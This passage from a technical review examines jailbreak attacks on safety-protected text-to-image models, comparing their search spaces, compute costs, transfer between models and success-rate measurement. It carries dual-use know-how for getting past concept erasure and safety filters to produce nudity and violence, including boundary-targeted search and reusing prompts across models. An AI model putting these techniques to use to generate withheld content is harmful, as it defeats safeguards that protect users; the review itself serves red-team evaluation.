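Random baselines give a rough idea of how common successful sequences are in real models. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 40 random tries per prompt, the number of I2P nudity prompts that got past ESD rose from 29 to 82 out of 142. If the 113 prompts that had not already got past ESD were all equally easy to break, about one try in 60 would succeed. Prompts surely differ, so successes must be much rarer for some of them. Still, if one five-token sequence in 60 works, more than 10²¹ sequences do.

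Comparing Chin and colleagues' random baseline with P4D-N shows that density doesn't settle the question either. Every row below has the same search space of 1.3 × 10⁷⁵ sequences.

| Target and content | 16 random tokens | P4D-N |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, French horns | 0.50% | 62.62% |
| ESD, nudity | 0.95% | 50.65% |
| Negative prompt, nudity | 2.64% | 25.44% |
| ESD, cars | 4.68% | 40.42% |
| SLD-Max, nudity | 8.21% | 25.67% |
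| SLD-Strong, nudity | 10.55% | 34.03% |
| SLD-Max, all of I2P | 12.45% | 22.05% |

P4D-N did best on the two targets where random tokens did worst. The rows use different test prompts, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the pattern is hard to explain by the size of the search space or the density of successes in it. More likely, ESD leaves a smooth objective that the optimiser can follow to rare successes, whereas the correction in SLD makes the objective less useful for finding them.

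Chin and colleagues have better evidence for this, from the test in which they switched the safety guidance off during the search and on again for the final pictures. P4D-N's success rate rose from 25.67% to 40.98% on SLD-Max and from 34.03% to 50.25% on SLD-Strong, but P4D-K hardly gained on SLD-Max (38.69% to 39.11%). Only the search objective had changed, since the search could return the same sequences in both cases and they were tested on the same protected model. Chin and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gain to removing a restriction that the guidance had placed on the space the search could explore.

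A poorly guided search can still be practical if each evaluation takes little compute. Ring-A-Bell's genetic algorithm can make about 600,000 evaluations per prompt because each one runs only the text encoder.

### What happens when the prompt gets longer

Prompt length is the easiest way to change the size of the search space, and three teams have tested it. Chin and colleagues ran P4D-N on nudity with 8, 16 and 32 tokens. They switched off both SLD's guidance and the negative prompt during the search.

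| Target | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | At least one length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.85% | 50.65% | 59.00% | 77.91% |
| SLD-Max | 35.29% | 40.98% | 38.24% | 66.34% |
| SLD-Strong | 47.32% | 50.25% | 45.54% | 77.98% |
| Negative prompt | 36.84% | 27.93% | 34.45% | 60.01% |

Going from 8 to 32 tokens multiplies the number of sequences by more than 10¹¹². The success rate rises by 4 percentage points on ESD and changes by less than 3 points on the other three targets. The 16-token prompts do worst on two targets and best on the other two, so there's no consistent trend.

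Chin and colleagues suggest that complicated scenes need longer prompts than simple ones. They recommend searching at several prompt lengths and pooling the results. Pooling three lengths does find many more successful prompts, but part of that gain must come from making three attempts. A fair comparison would pool three searches at the same length, each starting from new random tokens.

Hsu and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell with 16, 38 and 77 tokens, the last being the most that the encoder accepts.

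| Target | Nudity: 16 | Nudity: 38 | Nudity: 77 | Violence: 16 | Violence: 38 | Violence: 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93.68% | 87.37% | 85.26% | 87.6% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| ESD | 35.79% | 29.47% | 20.00% | 38.8% | 46.4% | 54.0% |
| SLD-Max | 42.11% | 32.63% | 23.16% | 13.6% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| SLD-Medium | 91.58% | 88.42% | 92.63% | 54.8% | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Negative prompt | 34.74% | 28.42% | 17.89% | 52.4% | 71.2% | 80.0% |

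Here, longer prompts made attacks less successful for nudity but more successful for violence. On ESD, the number of successful nudity prompts fell from 34 to 19 out of 95, while success for violence rose by 15 points. The unprotected model showed smaller changes in the same directions.

The optimiser may have caused the fall. If the genetic algorithm ran for the same number of generations at every length, it had fewer trials per position in longer prompts. But that would hurt the violence prompts too, so it can't be the only cause.

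The detectors may also affect the results. Extra tokens can add clothing or remove the person from the picture, like the spoiler words in the small example, which leaves nothing for NudeNet to detect. For Q16, extra tokens may instead add more disturbing content to detect. Hsu and colleagues don't test either explanation.

The paper also reports the settings for its violence results inconsistently. It gives the strength of the concept direction as 3 throughout this test, but the 77-token figures are identical to those it reports elsewhere for a strength of 5.5. If the shorter prompts used 3 and the 77-token prompts used 5.5, some of the rise comes from a stronger target embedding rather than from length. The comparison is sound if all three lengths used 5.5, as the main violence experiment did.

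Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tokens that UnlearnDiffAtk puts before each nudity prompt. Across seven lengths, its success rate on ESD ranged from 71.13% to 76.05% (101 to 108 of 142 prompts), while P4D's ranged from 65.49% to 73.24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more tokens generally help until the sequence becomes too long to optimise well, but a spread of seven prompts is too small to support that. UnlearnDiffAtk did best with five tokens, the number they used for their main results.

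The position of the tokens made more difference than their number. Moving the five tokens from the front of the prompt to the end lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's score by 9 points, although the number of possible sequences stayed the same.

### Ways to make the space smaller

Some methods deliberately limit which sequences the search can consider, most strictly by using a fixed character table. Zhuang and colleagues' QF-Attack can add only five characters to the prompt. If the table held the 95 printable characters of an ordinary English keyboard, there would be 7.7 billion possible strings, about 10¹³ times fewer than the possible sequences of five CLIP tokens.

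Even so, the search method matters a great deal in this small space. Random strings lowered the CLIP similarity between text and picture only from 0.277 to 0.271, while the genetic algorithm lowered it to 0.203 in about 1,000 trials (50 generations of 20 candidates). Effective strings are evidently rare, even among the few billion possible ones.

MMA-Diffusion's gradient-based shortlists limit the search less strictly than a character table, which permanently excludes anything not in it. A shortlist of 100 tokens for each of five positions leaves 10¹⁰ combinations, but a token left off the list in one round can appear on it in the next.

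Word substitution replaces words in an existing prompt with others of similar meaning. Five words with 20 candidates each give 3.2 million combinations. *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HTS-Attack (heuristic token search) as a method that recombines and mutates the tokens of promising prompts.

Liu and colleagues' own method, TCBS-Attack, also replaces tokens with similar ones, but it adds a different kind of limit. A safety filter is a classifier with a threshold, so it rejects some prompts only narrowly. TCBS-Attack uses extra evaluations on candidates that seem to be in this group. Liu and colleagues argue that small changes to these candidates are the most likely to reverse the filter's decision.

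Liu and colleagues tested TCBS-Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a text classifier before the model and the standard image filter after it. TCBS-Attack succeeded for 29.5% of 200 prompts with four images per prompt and Q16 as the detector, compared with 17.5% for HTS-Attack. They limited HTS-Attack to keeping 12 candidates per round so that both methods used a similar number of queries, which may have weakened HTS-Attack.

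Removing both filters from the search lowered TCBS-Attack's rate to 12.5%. This shows that feedback from the filters helps, but it doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of a narrower search near the boundary, because the change also removed the filters from the rule that selects which candidates survive. A search with no information about a filter will produce more prompts that the filter blocks, and the share of prompts that passed the text classifier fell from 45% to 24%.

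### Does a smaller space cost success?

In *Antelope*, a paper on another attack that adds optimised words to a prompt, Zhao, Chen and Gao (2024) say that the character table makes QF-Attack efficient, but that its prompts match the intended picture poorly.

Their own results only partly support this. For nudity on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, QF-Attack succeeded on 70.27% of prompts and took under three minutes per prompt, while MMA-Diffusion succeeded on 70.87% and took about half an hour. Their images had similar FID scores, 34.92 and 33.18 respectively (lower is better). The restriction seems to hurt more on the protected models, where QF-Attack was 4 points behind for nudity on ESD and 9 points behind on SLD-Max. For violence, however, the two tied on ESD, and QF-Attack was 7 points ahead on SLD-Max.

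The near tie on the unprotected model may not reflect the quality of either search. QF-Attack keeps the original I2P prompt, which often produces nudity on its own, so the method can have a high success rate even if its added characters contribute nothing. In Hsu and colleagues' test of 95 prompts on the unprotected model, the original text succeeded for 52.63% of the prompts and QF-Attack's version for 51.58%. On ESD, QF-Attack halved the success rate, from 12.63% to 6.32%.

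Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view on efficiency in *PLA*, arguing that word substitution does badly because its search space is too small and that gradient-based training can use a much larger one. Their attack, PLA (prompt learning attack), trains an encoder whose output helps a language model write the prompt. It estimates the gradient from the images the target model generates, so it doesn't need that model's weights.

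For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, PLA's better version succeeded on 91.45% of prompts, averaged over three image checkers, while SneakyPrompt, a substitution method guided by reinforcement learning, reached 37.89%. The methods differ in much more than the size of their search space, and ablations by Lyu and colleagues show how much the other differences matter. On SDXL, replacing only PLA's gradient estimate with a standard one cut the success rate from 95.37% to 58.44%. On SLD, leaving out the part of the objective that compares images cut it from 93.41% to 74.66%. Neither change altered the set of prompts the language model could write.

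It's also unclear whether PLA's search space is larger in any useful sense, because the language model restricts it too by making some token sequences far more likely than others.

Comparisons between QF-Attack and MMA-Diffusion show how little can be concluded from rankings of whole methods. The table gives success rates from three teams.

| Test | QF-Attack (five characters) | MMA-Diffusion (token vocabulary) |
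|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 70.27% | 70.87% |
| Lyu and colleagues: nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with filters | 24.71% | 77.76% |
| Liu and colleagues: mixed content, Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a strict text classifier | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: the same with a more lenient text classifier | 37.5% | 29.5% |

The larger search space gives much better results in one test, equal results in another and worse results in the other two. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the strict classifier blocked 94.5% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, which explains most of its low score. Liu and colleagues also ran QF-Attack with greedy search, the weakest of the three optimisers in Zhuang and colleagues' comparison. The filters and optimisers could account for all of these differences.

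A fair test would change only the size of the search space. Liu and colleagues come closest by varying the number of similar tokens from which TCBS-Attack draws each replacement. Against the Q16 detector, the attack succeeded for 60% of prompts with 5 candidates, 80% with 20 and 73.3% with 35. The corresponding rates against a second detector were 60%, 70% and 66.7%. Judging by the percentages, they probably used only 30 prompts, in which case the rise on Q16 was six prompts and the later fall was two.

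These numbers fit the idea that a very short list leaves out useful tokens and that lengthening the list soon stops helping. But they are weak evidence about the space as a whole, because each round starts from the tokens the previous round chose. Over 50 rounds, a search can move far beyond its first list, so the list's length mostly limits how far the search can go in one step.

It is therefore plausible that very tight limits, such as a handful of characters or five synonyms per word, make an attack more efficient but less successful. With looser limits, no result here shows that a larger space makes an attack stronger. For a tester who wants a stronger attack, a better objective or optimiser is a more promising first step, since changing only those shifted success rates by 15 to 37 points in tests by Chin and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues.

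### Shrinking the space as a defence

A defender can also shrink the search space by banning words. If a filter bans 1,000 of CLIP's 49,408 tokens, 90% of five-token sequences and 72% of 16-token sequences remain. The ban is useful only if it removes most of the successful sequences. When Liu and colleagues excluded every token containing a word from a list of sensitive terms, TCBS-Attack still succeeded for 52.5% of prompts against the more lenient text classifier.

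Limiting prompt length looks like an even less promising defense. Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts worked best against ESD at 16 tokens, the shortest length Hsu and colleagues tried, and UnlearnDiffAtk adds only three to five tokens to the original prompt.

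## What a search costs

How long a search takes depends on how many evaluations the optimiser makes and what each one costs, and the size of the search space determines neither. For $n$ test prompts that share the same preparation, the cost per prompt is

$$C=\frac{S}{n}+N\,p+V .$$

Here $S$ is the set-up cost, such as training a model that writes prompts. $N$ is the number of evaluations per prompt, $p$ is the cost of each evaluation, and $V$ is the cost of generating and checking the final pictures. Costs can be measured in computation, time or queries. If the search succeeds for a share $r$ of the prompts, each success costs $C/r$ on average, so a ten-minute search that works half the time takes 20 minutes per success.

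Papers usually report a single time in minutes, often without making clear which of these terms it includes. The methods' published settings provide a rough check.

### Counting evaluations

A convenient unit of compute is one forward pass through the denoiser. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes roughly as long as the forward pass when the weights stay fixed. Generating an image in 25 steps takes 50 forward passes, because classifier-free guidance needs two predictions per step.

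Each P4D update runs the reference model forward and the target model forward and backward, so the 3,000 updates take about 9,000 passes. P4D also generates a test picture every 50 updates. These 60 pictures take another 3,000 passes, so checking accounts for a quarter of the denoiser computation.

UnlearnDiffAtk runs only one denoiser, so its maximum of 2,000 gradient evaluations takes about 4,000 passes. Generating one 25-step test image in each of its 40 iterations would add 2,000 passes.

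| Method | Evaluations per prompt | What each one runs | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D, search | 3,000 | Two denoisers forward, one backward | 9,000 denoiser |
| P4D, test pictures | 60 | 25 steps with guidance | 3,000 denoiser |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, search | 2,000 | One denoiser forward and backward | 4,000 denoiser |
| Ring-A-Bell | Up to 600,000 | Text encoder forward | 600,000 encoder |
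| JPA | 600 | Text encoder forward and backward | 1,200 encoder |

A search that uses only the text encoder can still be slow. Ring-A-Bell takes less computation than P4D only if one denoiser pass takes more than 50 encoder passes. That may well be true, since the encoder is much smaller, but the margin is unlikely to be very large. JPA needs 500 times fewer encoder passes than Ring-A-Bell and should be by far the fastest method in the table.

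### Minutes per prompt on known hardware

Zhang and colleagues timed UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The last column is the unweighted average of UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates across the models and types of content in each group.

| Withheld content | Learnable tokens | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | UnlearnDiffAtk's average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe concepts | 5 | 34.70 min | 26.29 min | 82% |
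| Objects | 3 | 43.65 min | 31.32 min | 71% |
| Van Gogh's style | 3 | 50.79 min | 38.87 min | 65% |

UnlearnDiffAtk takes about a quarter less time than P4D, roughly as expected from the pass counts if both methods used the same schedule. With 2,000 evaluations and one test picture per iteration, P4D would need 8,000 passes and UnlearnDiffAtk 6,000, a ratio of 1.33, and the measured time ratio for unsafe concepts is 1.32. With its original settings, P4D would have taken about twice as long as UnlearnDiffAtk.

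Searches with three tokens took longer than searches with five, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference in time. Search times rise as success rates fall, as expected if a search stops once it finds a working prompt, because failed searches then use the whole budget. In that case, the pass counts above are upper limits, and a stronger safety measure makes the same attack take longer.

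One search takes 26.29 minutes on an A6000, so searching all 1,625 unsafe-concept prompts on three protected models would take 89 days on a single card. Forget-Me-Not can reportedly erase a concept in about 30 seconds, so a single search takes about 50 times as long as the quickest erasure. Developers who want to run attacks during training therefore need much faster ones.

### A timing table that doesn't add up

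Ma and colleagues compare seven methods and report that JPA is about four times as fast as the next fastest. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed three existing searches as baselines for their own attack, APT, which is unrelated to the older language-model method called AutoPrompt. Neither group names its hardware. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give total hours for nudity, averaged over four protected models. The last column shows those hours divided by the 200 test prompts for each model.

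| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk's tests | JPA's tests | APT's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 34.70 min | 30.70 min | 23.0 min |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.29 min | 26.29 min | 9.9 min |
| Ring-A-Bell | – | 62.50 min | 8.3 min |
| Random characters | – | 29.08 min | – |
| QF-Attack | – | 55.42 min | – |
| SneakyPrompt | – | 59.18 min | – |
| JPA | – | 6.72 min | – |

The JPA column's figure for UnlearnDiffAtk matches the earlier paper's to the hundredth of a minute. Two separate measurements would hardly ever agree that closely, so Ma and colleagues probably copied it. Their P4D figure differs from the earlier one by a single digit and may be a copy with a typo. If both were copied, JPA's fourfold lead comes from comparing times on an A6000 with times on an unknown machine.

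The random baseline took 29 minutes, longer than UnlearnDiffAtk's gradient search, even though choosing random characters takes almost no time. Most of those 29 minutes must have been spent generating and checking images, and the other times in the column may include similar work.

QF-Attack's 55 minutes don't fit its usual settings either. It tries only about 1,000 candidates, while Ring-A-Bell tries up to 600,000 in about the same time, and Zhao and colleagues measured under three minutes per prompt for QF-Attack. The column may give time per success, since Ma and colleagues write that JPA produces a successful prompt in 6.72 minutes. QF-Attack succeeded on only 5.94% of their nudity prompts against ESD, so at three minutes per search, each success would take about 50 minutes. But the column's heading is attack time per prompt, and the figure apparently copied for UnlearnDiffAtk is an average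 over all prompts.

Ring-A-Bell's time may cover three searches, because its success rates in the same paper pool three configurations and it is unclear whether the timing table adds up their times. If it does, one search took about 21 minutes, which is still more than twice the figure from APT's tests, where Ring-A-Bell was the fastest of the three baselines. The P4D figure in those tests is similarly ambiguous, because the paper's success rates for P4D pool several searches.

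JPA is probably still fast, since 600 small updates take very little computation. But the factor of four is unreliable, and the published timings don't show whether Ring-A-Bell is faster or slower than the searches that use the denoiser. To be useful, a timing would need to include the hardware and the stopping rule, and list search time and image generation time separately.

### Paying in queries

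A tester with only query access has to generate complete images, and these add up quickly, as *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) shows. Its method searches for four tokens that make unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a chosen ordinary object. Chin and colleagues adapted this method as a baseline for P4D under the name Advprompt.

Maus and colleagues allow up to 5,000 prompts per search, or 10,000 for the harder task of placing the tokens before a phrase that describes something else. Each prompt needs five pictures because the result varies with the starting noise, so a full search could use 25,000 or 50,000 pictures. At 25 steps per picture, that is 1.25 or 2.5 million denoiser passes, 100 to 200 times as many as P4D uses. If a hosted service charged one cent per picture, a full search could cost $250 or $500. Maus and colleagues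 did not test hosted services systematically because of the expense.

The reported run time is much shorter than these limits suggest. A run took 30 to 60 minutes on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. Making 25,000 pictures in an hour would require about seven per second, so most runs probably ended early. A run stops after 1,000 prompts without progress, or 3,000 on the harder task. The maximum budget therefore overstates what a typical run uses, perhaps by several times.

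The choice of optimiser affects how much a search gains from each query. Square Attack changes about a tenth of the embedding values at random and keeps any improvement. TuRBO fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which prompts to try next. It searches only within a region around the best prompt found, widening the region when the search succeeds and shrinking it when the search stalls. Under the same limits, TuRBO succeeded for 18.5% of 400 object classes, compared with 1.5% for Square Attack.

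Set-up can take queries too. In some tests, Maus and colleagues banned every token that produces the target object on its own. To find these tokens, they had to score all of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries, which took so many queries that they limited the tests to 32 classes. A tester could reduce this work by saving each token's pictures and reusing them for every class, since the pictures don't depend on the target object.

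Refusals make query searches harder because the optimiser needs a graded score to tell whether a failed prompt was close to working. Maus and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no result may carry too little information. *HTS-Attack* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by scoring the picture if the target returns one, and ranking the prompt by its text similarity to the original request if the target refuses. The text score gives the search some direction, but it doesn't measure how close the prompt came to passing the filter.

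HTS-Attack also uses text similarity to save queries. It changes tokens at random, discards candidates whose text embeddings are too far from the original prompt's, and sends only the rest to the target. If $M$ candidates pass this check, the method keeps the best $N$, combines them in pairs and makes $Z$ random changes to each. That takes at most

$$M+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}+NZ$$

queries for the round, since the new candidates have to pass the same check. With $M=20$, $N=4$ and $Z=3$, for example, the limit is 38. Cheap encoder evaluations thus replace some expensive queries. The risk is that the check throws away prompts that would have worked.

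Minutes are a poor measure for this kind of search. The number of pictures generated determines what an attack would cost on a hosted service, and that number can't be calculated from the 59 minutes Ma and colleagues give for SneakyPrompt, which also learns from queries.

### Reusing prompts on other models

A tester can avoid many searches by reusing prompts found on one model to test others. Hsu and colleagues, for example, tested eight models with the same batch of Ring-A-Bell prompts. Even at 62.5 minutes of search per prompt, that averages under eight minutes for each model the prompt was tested on.

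Prompts optimised against one protected model can work on others too. Zhang and colleagues took nudity prompts found on an ESD model and tried them on three versions of Stable Diffusion protected with Forget-Me-Not:

| Forget-Me-Not applied to | P4D prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 83.80% | 81.69% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 40.84% | 39.44% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.18% | 49.30% |

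On version 1.4, a new search aimed directly at Forget-Me-Not reached 97.89% with either method, so the old prompts achieved most of that success without further search. But in Ma and colleagues' tests, 66.90% of the original prompts already got past Forget-Me-Not without an attack, so the search accounts for only part of these success rates.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the especially low rates on version 2.0 to its strictly filtered training data. The different text encoder in the 2.x versions may also contribute.

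APT's tests cover more safety measures, including AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder, and Receler, which trains extra components added to the denoiser. Liu, Zhang and colleagues took the nudity prompts that succeeded on each model and tried them on the other three.

| Prompts found on | Successful prompts | On ESD | On SLD-Max | On Receler | On AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 123 | – | 59.35% | 41.46% | 9.76% |
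| SLD-Max | 141 | 43.97% | – | 39.72% | 11.35% |
| Receler | 73 | 45.21% | 72.60% | – | 10.96% |
| AdvUnlearn | 61 | 63.93% | 77.05% | 70.49% | – |

The original table is labeled "P4D-N", the name of a different attack, but its percentages correspond to whole numbers of APT's successful prompts.

Prompts found on AdvUnlearn transferred best, while prompts found on the other models rarely worked on AdvUnlearn. This suggests searching on the most resistant model first and reusing the results, though the selection of test prompts may exaggerate the advantage. Each model's test set contains prompts that the model had blocked. Some of the prompts AdvUnlearn blocked may have produced nudity on ESD or SLD-Max even without the attack, and they would still count as successful transfers. Running the original prompts on all four models would show how many did.

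Trying a reused prompt on a second model takes only a few pictures. If the prompt works, it proves that the second model can fail, but a prompt that doesn't work is only weak evidence that the model is safe. At most 11.35% of the prompts from other models worked on AdvUnlearn, yet APT broke it with 30.5% of test prompts after training directly against it.

### Training a model to write the prompts

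APT spreads its computation over many prompts in another way, by training a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to add a short ending to any prompt. After training, each new prompt needs only one run of the language model and no search. Liu, Zhang and colleagues claim that this makes APT nearly 1,000 times faster than earlier methods.

The claimed speedup excludes training time. On average across four protected models, APT wrote its test prompts in 41 seconds, while the baselines took 27.5 to 76.5 hours. That makes APT 2,400 to 6,700 times as fast, an even larger speedup than claimed. But training took 13.5 hours, according to the paper's supplement. With training included, APT was twice as fast as Ring-A-Bell, 2.4 times as fast as UnlearnDiffAtk and 5.7 times as fast as P4D.

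These ratios depend on the number of prompts. The next table extends the reported times to other prompt counts, assuming that each method's time per prompt stays the same.

| Test prompts | APT with training | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.5 h | 6.9 h | 8.3 h | 19.1 h |
| 200 | 13.5 h | 27.5 h | 33.0 h | 76.5 h |
| 1,000 | 13.6 h | 138 h | 165 h | 383 h |
| 5,000 | 13.8 h | 688 h | 825 h | 1,913 h |

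With training time included, APT becomes faster than P4D at 36 prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk at 82 and Ring-A-Bell at 99. To be a thousand times as fast as Ring-A-Bell overall, it would need about 170,000 prompts, roughly 36 times as many as I2P contains.

The 41 seconds can't include the final check either. The tests use three pictures per prompt, or 600 in total, so the check would have to generate almost 15 pictures per second. At half a second per picture, it would take five minutes, far longer than writing the prompts. The other methods also have to generate these pictures, but five minutes adds little to their total time.

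Most of the training time goes on a search that resembles the older ones. For each training prompt, APT builds an ending of up to 15 tokens, one token at a time. It tries 12 candidates for the first token and keeps the best four. For every later token it tries 12 continuations of each of those four, and again keeps the best four. It judges each candidate by generating a picture and comparing it with examples of unsafe content. If it makes one picture per candidate, a 15-token ending takes

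$$12+14\times 4\times 12=684$$

pictures, and the 100 training prompts take 68,400.

One batch reportedly takes 33 minutes. If each batch contains four prompts, 25 batches would take 13.75 hours, very close to the reported total. The search would then take about eight minutes per training prompt, the same as Ring-A-Bell in these tests. So APT's search is no faster than the older ones, and its advantage comes entirely from reusing what the language model learned.

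That advantage disappears if the tester has to retrain for every new test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried language models trained on nudity and violence on three other kinds of content, with SLD-Max as the target:

| Content | Trained on nudity | Trained on violence | Trained on this content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 12% | 14% | 25% |
| Self-harm | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Shocking images | 31% | 24% | 38% |

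A developer who wants good results on five kinds of content may therefore need five training runs, which take about 68 hours in total for each protected model. This doesn't include the manual preparation for each run. The tester supplies a word list, a collection of unsafe example pictures and a short phrase that steers the language model towards the content.

Adding that phrase to the prompts, with no training or search, succeeded on 19.5% of nudity prompts against AdvUnlearn. The full method succeeded on 30.5%, so training gained 22 more prompts out of 200. Against SLD-Max, the phrase alone succeeded on 6.5% and the full method on 70.5%. Testing a handwritten phrase takes minutes, so a developer should try one before spending 13.5 hours on training.

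On a hosted service, the need for 68,400 training pictures could be a bigger obstacle than the hours required. Liu, Zhang and colleagues avoid this obstacle by preparing prompts on the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 and then trying them on Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. They show examples that worked but give no success rate.

In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that trained prompt writers are too expensive because good results typically require language models with tens of billions of parameters. That overstates the requirement for APT, whose model has eight billion. The JANUS method uses no language model. It turns the unsafe prompt and a copy without the explicit words into two probability distributions over tokens, then learns how to mix them from the pictures and refusals the target returns.

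Each distribution has two trainable values for every vocabulary entry at every position, or about 1.6 million with CLIP's vocabulary and 16 positions. Feedback from the target adjusts only the mixture, which has far fewer values. This should reduce the number of queries, because tuning a few values takes far fewer trials than tuning a million.

Zheng and colleagues claim that JANUS is more computationally efficient than earlier attacks, but any advantage over APT should depend on the number of prompts. JANUS builds its distributions from one prompt and learns a mixture for it, so its total compute grows with every prompt tested. APT needs little extra compute per prompt after training. This favours APT for a developer who tests thousands of prompts against the same model, and JANUS for one who has only a few.

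## How success rates are measured and compared

Zhang and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD on 76.05% of 142 nudity prompts. When Ma and colleagues ran the same attack against ESD on the same prompts for their JPA paper, it succeeded on 51.00%. P4D's rate is also much lower in the JPA paper, at 45.86% compared with 69.71%.

Both papers also tested the original prompts and a random baseline, and those rates differ too:

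| Test on ESD, nudity | Zhang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, no attack | 20.42% | 10.56% | 9.9 |
| Random text | 57.75% | 38.03% | 19.7 |
| P4D | 69.71% | 45.86% | 23.9 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05% | 51.00% | 25.1 |

Search settings can't explain the gap for the original prompts, because those prompts were run without a search. Either Ma and colleagues' copy of ESD blocks more, or their detector flags less. After subtracting the no-attack rates, the two papers still differ by about 15 points for UnlearnDiffAtk and 14 for P4D. Weaker attack settings could explain this remaining difference, but a target that resists ordinary prompts better probably resists optimised ones better too. UnlearnDiffAtk leads P4D by 6.3 points in one paper and 5.1 in the other, so the ranking here is much more stable than the rates.

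The JPA paper's figures may also leave out some prompts. The paper gives P4D a 45.86% success rate on ESD, which is impossible with 142 prompts because 65 successes give 45.77% and 66 give 46.48%. P4D's rates on ESD, Forget-Me-Not and SLD-Strong all match whole numbers of successes out of 133. If nine prompts are missing, P4D's rate on ESD over all 142 is between 43% and 49%, still far below 69.71%.

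### Same names, different tests

ESD is a training procedure, so each team that runs it gets its own model. Ma and colleagues trained theirs to erase the concept "nudity". The resulting model depends on the erasure strength and on which layers the team trains, so two papers that both list "ESD" may have attacked quite different models.

The name NudeNet also refers to different tests in different papers. Chin and colleagues use its image classifier, which scores the whole picture, and count a score above 0.45 as unsafe. Ma and colleagues use its detector, which looks for body parts, and count a picture as unsafe if it finds an exposed breast, buttocks, genitals or anus. Zhang and colleagues say they use NudeNet but don't list labels or a threshold. Readers need to know both, because adding a label or lowering a threshold can raise a success rate but never lower it.

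The number of pictures per prompt has a larger effect. If each picture independently shows the withheld content with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ pictures shows it is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Chance per picture | 1 picture | 3 pictures | 4 pictures | 40 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 55% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 34% | 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 76% | over 99% |

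Chin and colleagues generate three pictures per prompt in their final test, so each prompt has three chances to succeed. A search that tests its prompt after every update and stops at the first flagged picture gets many more. UnlearnDiffAtk runs for 40 iterations, so it could get 40 chances. Scoring only one picture from the final prompt would give a lower success rate for the same search.

The way success is counted matters a lot when comparing Zhang and colleagues' two random baselines, which appear in the same table but measure different things. Random text scored 57.75%, or 82 of 142 prompts, which suggests that a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 40 tries worked. The other baseline kept the original prompts and changed only the random seed. Its score of 14.01% is the share of successful tries, averaged over all prompts. If every prompt had a 14% chance of success per seed,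 nearly all of them would succeed at least once in 40 tries. Prompts surely differ, so the share that would succeed at least once is lower than that, but it may be far above 14.01%.

The original seeds had a success rate of 20.42%, higher than that of random seeds. This is probably a selection effect that new seeds don't benefit from. Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that produce the content on unprotected Stable Diffusion, and they kept the seed that I2P records for each prompt.

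### Which prompts count as successes

The papers also disagree about what to do with prompts that fail before any attack. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that already produce the withheld content on the protected model, and $g$ the share of the remaining prompts that the search breaks. Zhang and colleagues report

$$\text{ASR}=b+(1-b)\,g .$$

Chin and colleagues remove the prompts in $b$ before the attack and report only $g$, which they call the failure rate. For ESD, they kept 361 of I2P's 854 nudity prompts.

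The first definition gives an attack a higher ASR when the target model is weaker. Suppose a search succeeds on half of the prompts that each model blocks. Its ASR would be 50% on a model that blocks every prompt, but 83% on Forget-Me-Not, where 66.90% of Ma and colleagues' prompts succeeded without an attack.

Excluding the prompts that worked without an attack converts Zhang and colleagues' results to the other definition. On ESD, this removes 29 of their 142 prompts and leaves 113. UnlearnDiffAtk broke 79 of those, or 70%, and P4D's loss broke 70, or 62%. The original P4D variants scored 50.65% and 47.19% in Chin and colleagues' test, so P4D's loss still scored about 11 and 15 points higher in Zhang and colleagues' test, compared with 19 and 23 points higher in the raw figures. Zhang and colleagues write that they had confirmed beforehand that the protected models do not produce the content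 from the original prompts, but their own no-attack figures contradict this.

Ma and colleagues appear to use another definition, scoring only the altered prompts. In their table, QF-Attack has a success rate of 5.94% on ESD, lower than the 10.56% for no attack. This could not happen if prompts that worked without the attack also counted as successes.

Removing the broken prompts has a drawback, because three safe pictures don't prove that a prompt is safe. A prompt with a 10% chance of showing the content in each picture passes the filter 73% of the time. At least one of three new pictures from the same prompt would show the content 27% of the time, without any attack. Chin and colleagues reuse I2P's seeds, so the original prompt keeps giving the same safe pictures, but changing the text gives new ones. Some of P4D's successes may therefore be due to chance. Rerunning the original prompts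 with new seeds would measure how many.

### Why random tokens score 1% or 38%

A random baseline shows how much of a success rate comes from the optimiser only if it matches the attack in every other respect. On ESD, random characters succeeded on 38.03% of Ma and colleagues' prompts. In Chin and colleagues' paper, random tokens succeeded on 0.95% or 14.13% of prompts.

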